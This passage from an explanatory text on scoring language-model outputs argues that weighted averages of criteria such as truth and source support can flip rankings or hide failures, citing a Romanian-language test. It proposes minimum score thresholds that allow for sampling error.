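The choice of weights can decide which output wins. Output A beats Output B by 0.83 to 0.69 if truth counts twice, but loses by the same margin if source support does. Both weightings are defensible, because someone settling a quiz question needs the right year, while someone checking a summary needs to know whether it matches the document.

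An average also lets a strength make up for an unrelated failure. *GMTW-Ro*, a Romanian-language test, scores language quality separately from whether the answer meets the task's requirements. Models that wrote fluent Romanian with the correct accents didn't necessarily do what the task asked. Averaging the two scores would let good Romanian raise a model's result even when it failed the task.

Minimum scores prevent this. An evaluator could require a system to score at least 90% for true answers and 90% for source support on a large set of questions, then rank only the systems that pass, by whichever measure matters most to the user. A system that often produced answers like Output A would fail on support, and one that often produced answers like Output B would fail on truth, so the reason for rejecting each would be clear. The minimums need a margin for sampling error, because a system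 that is right exactly 90% of the time has close to an even chance of scoring below 90% on a set of 200 questions.
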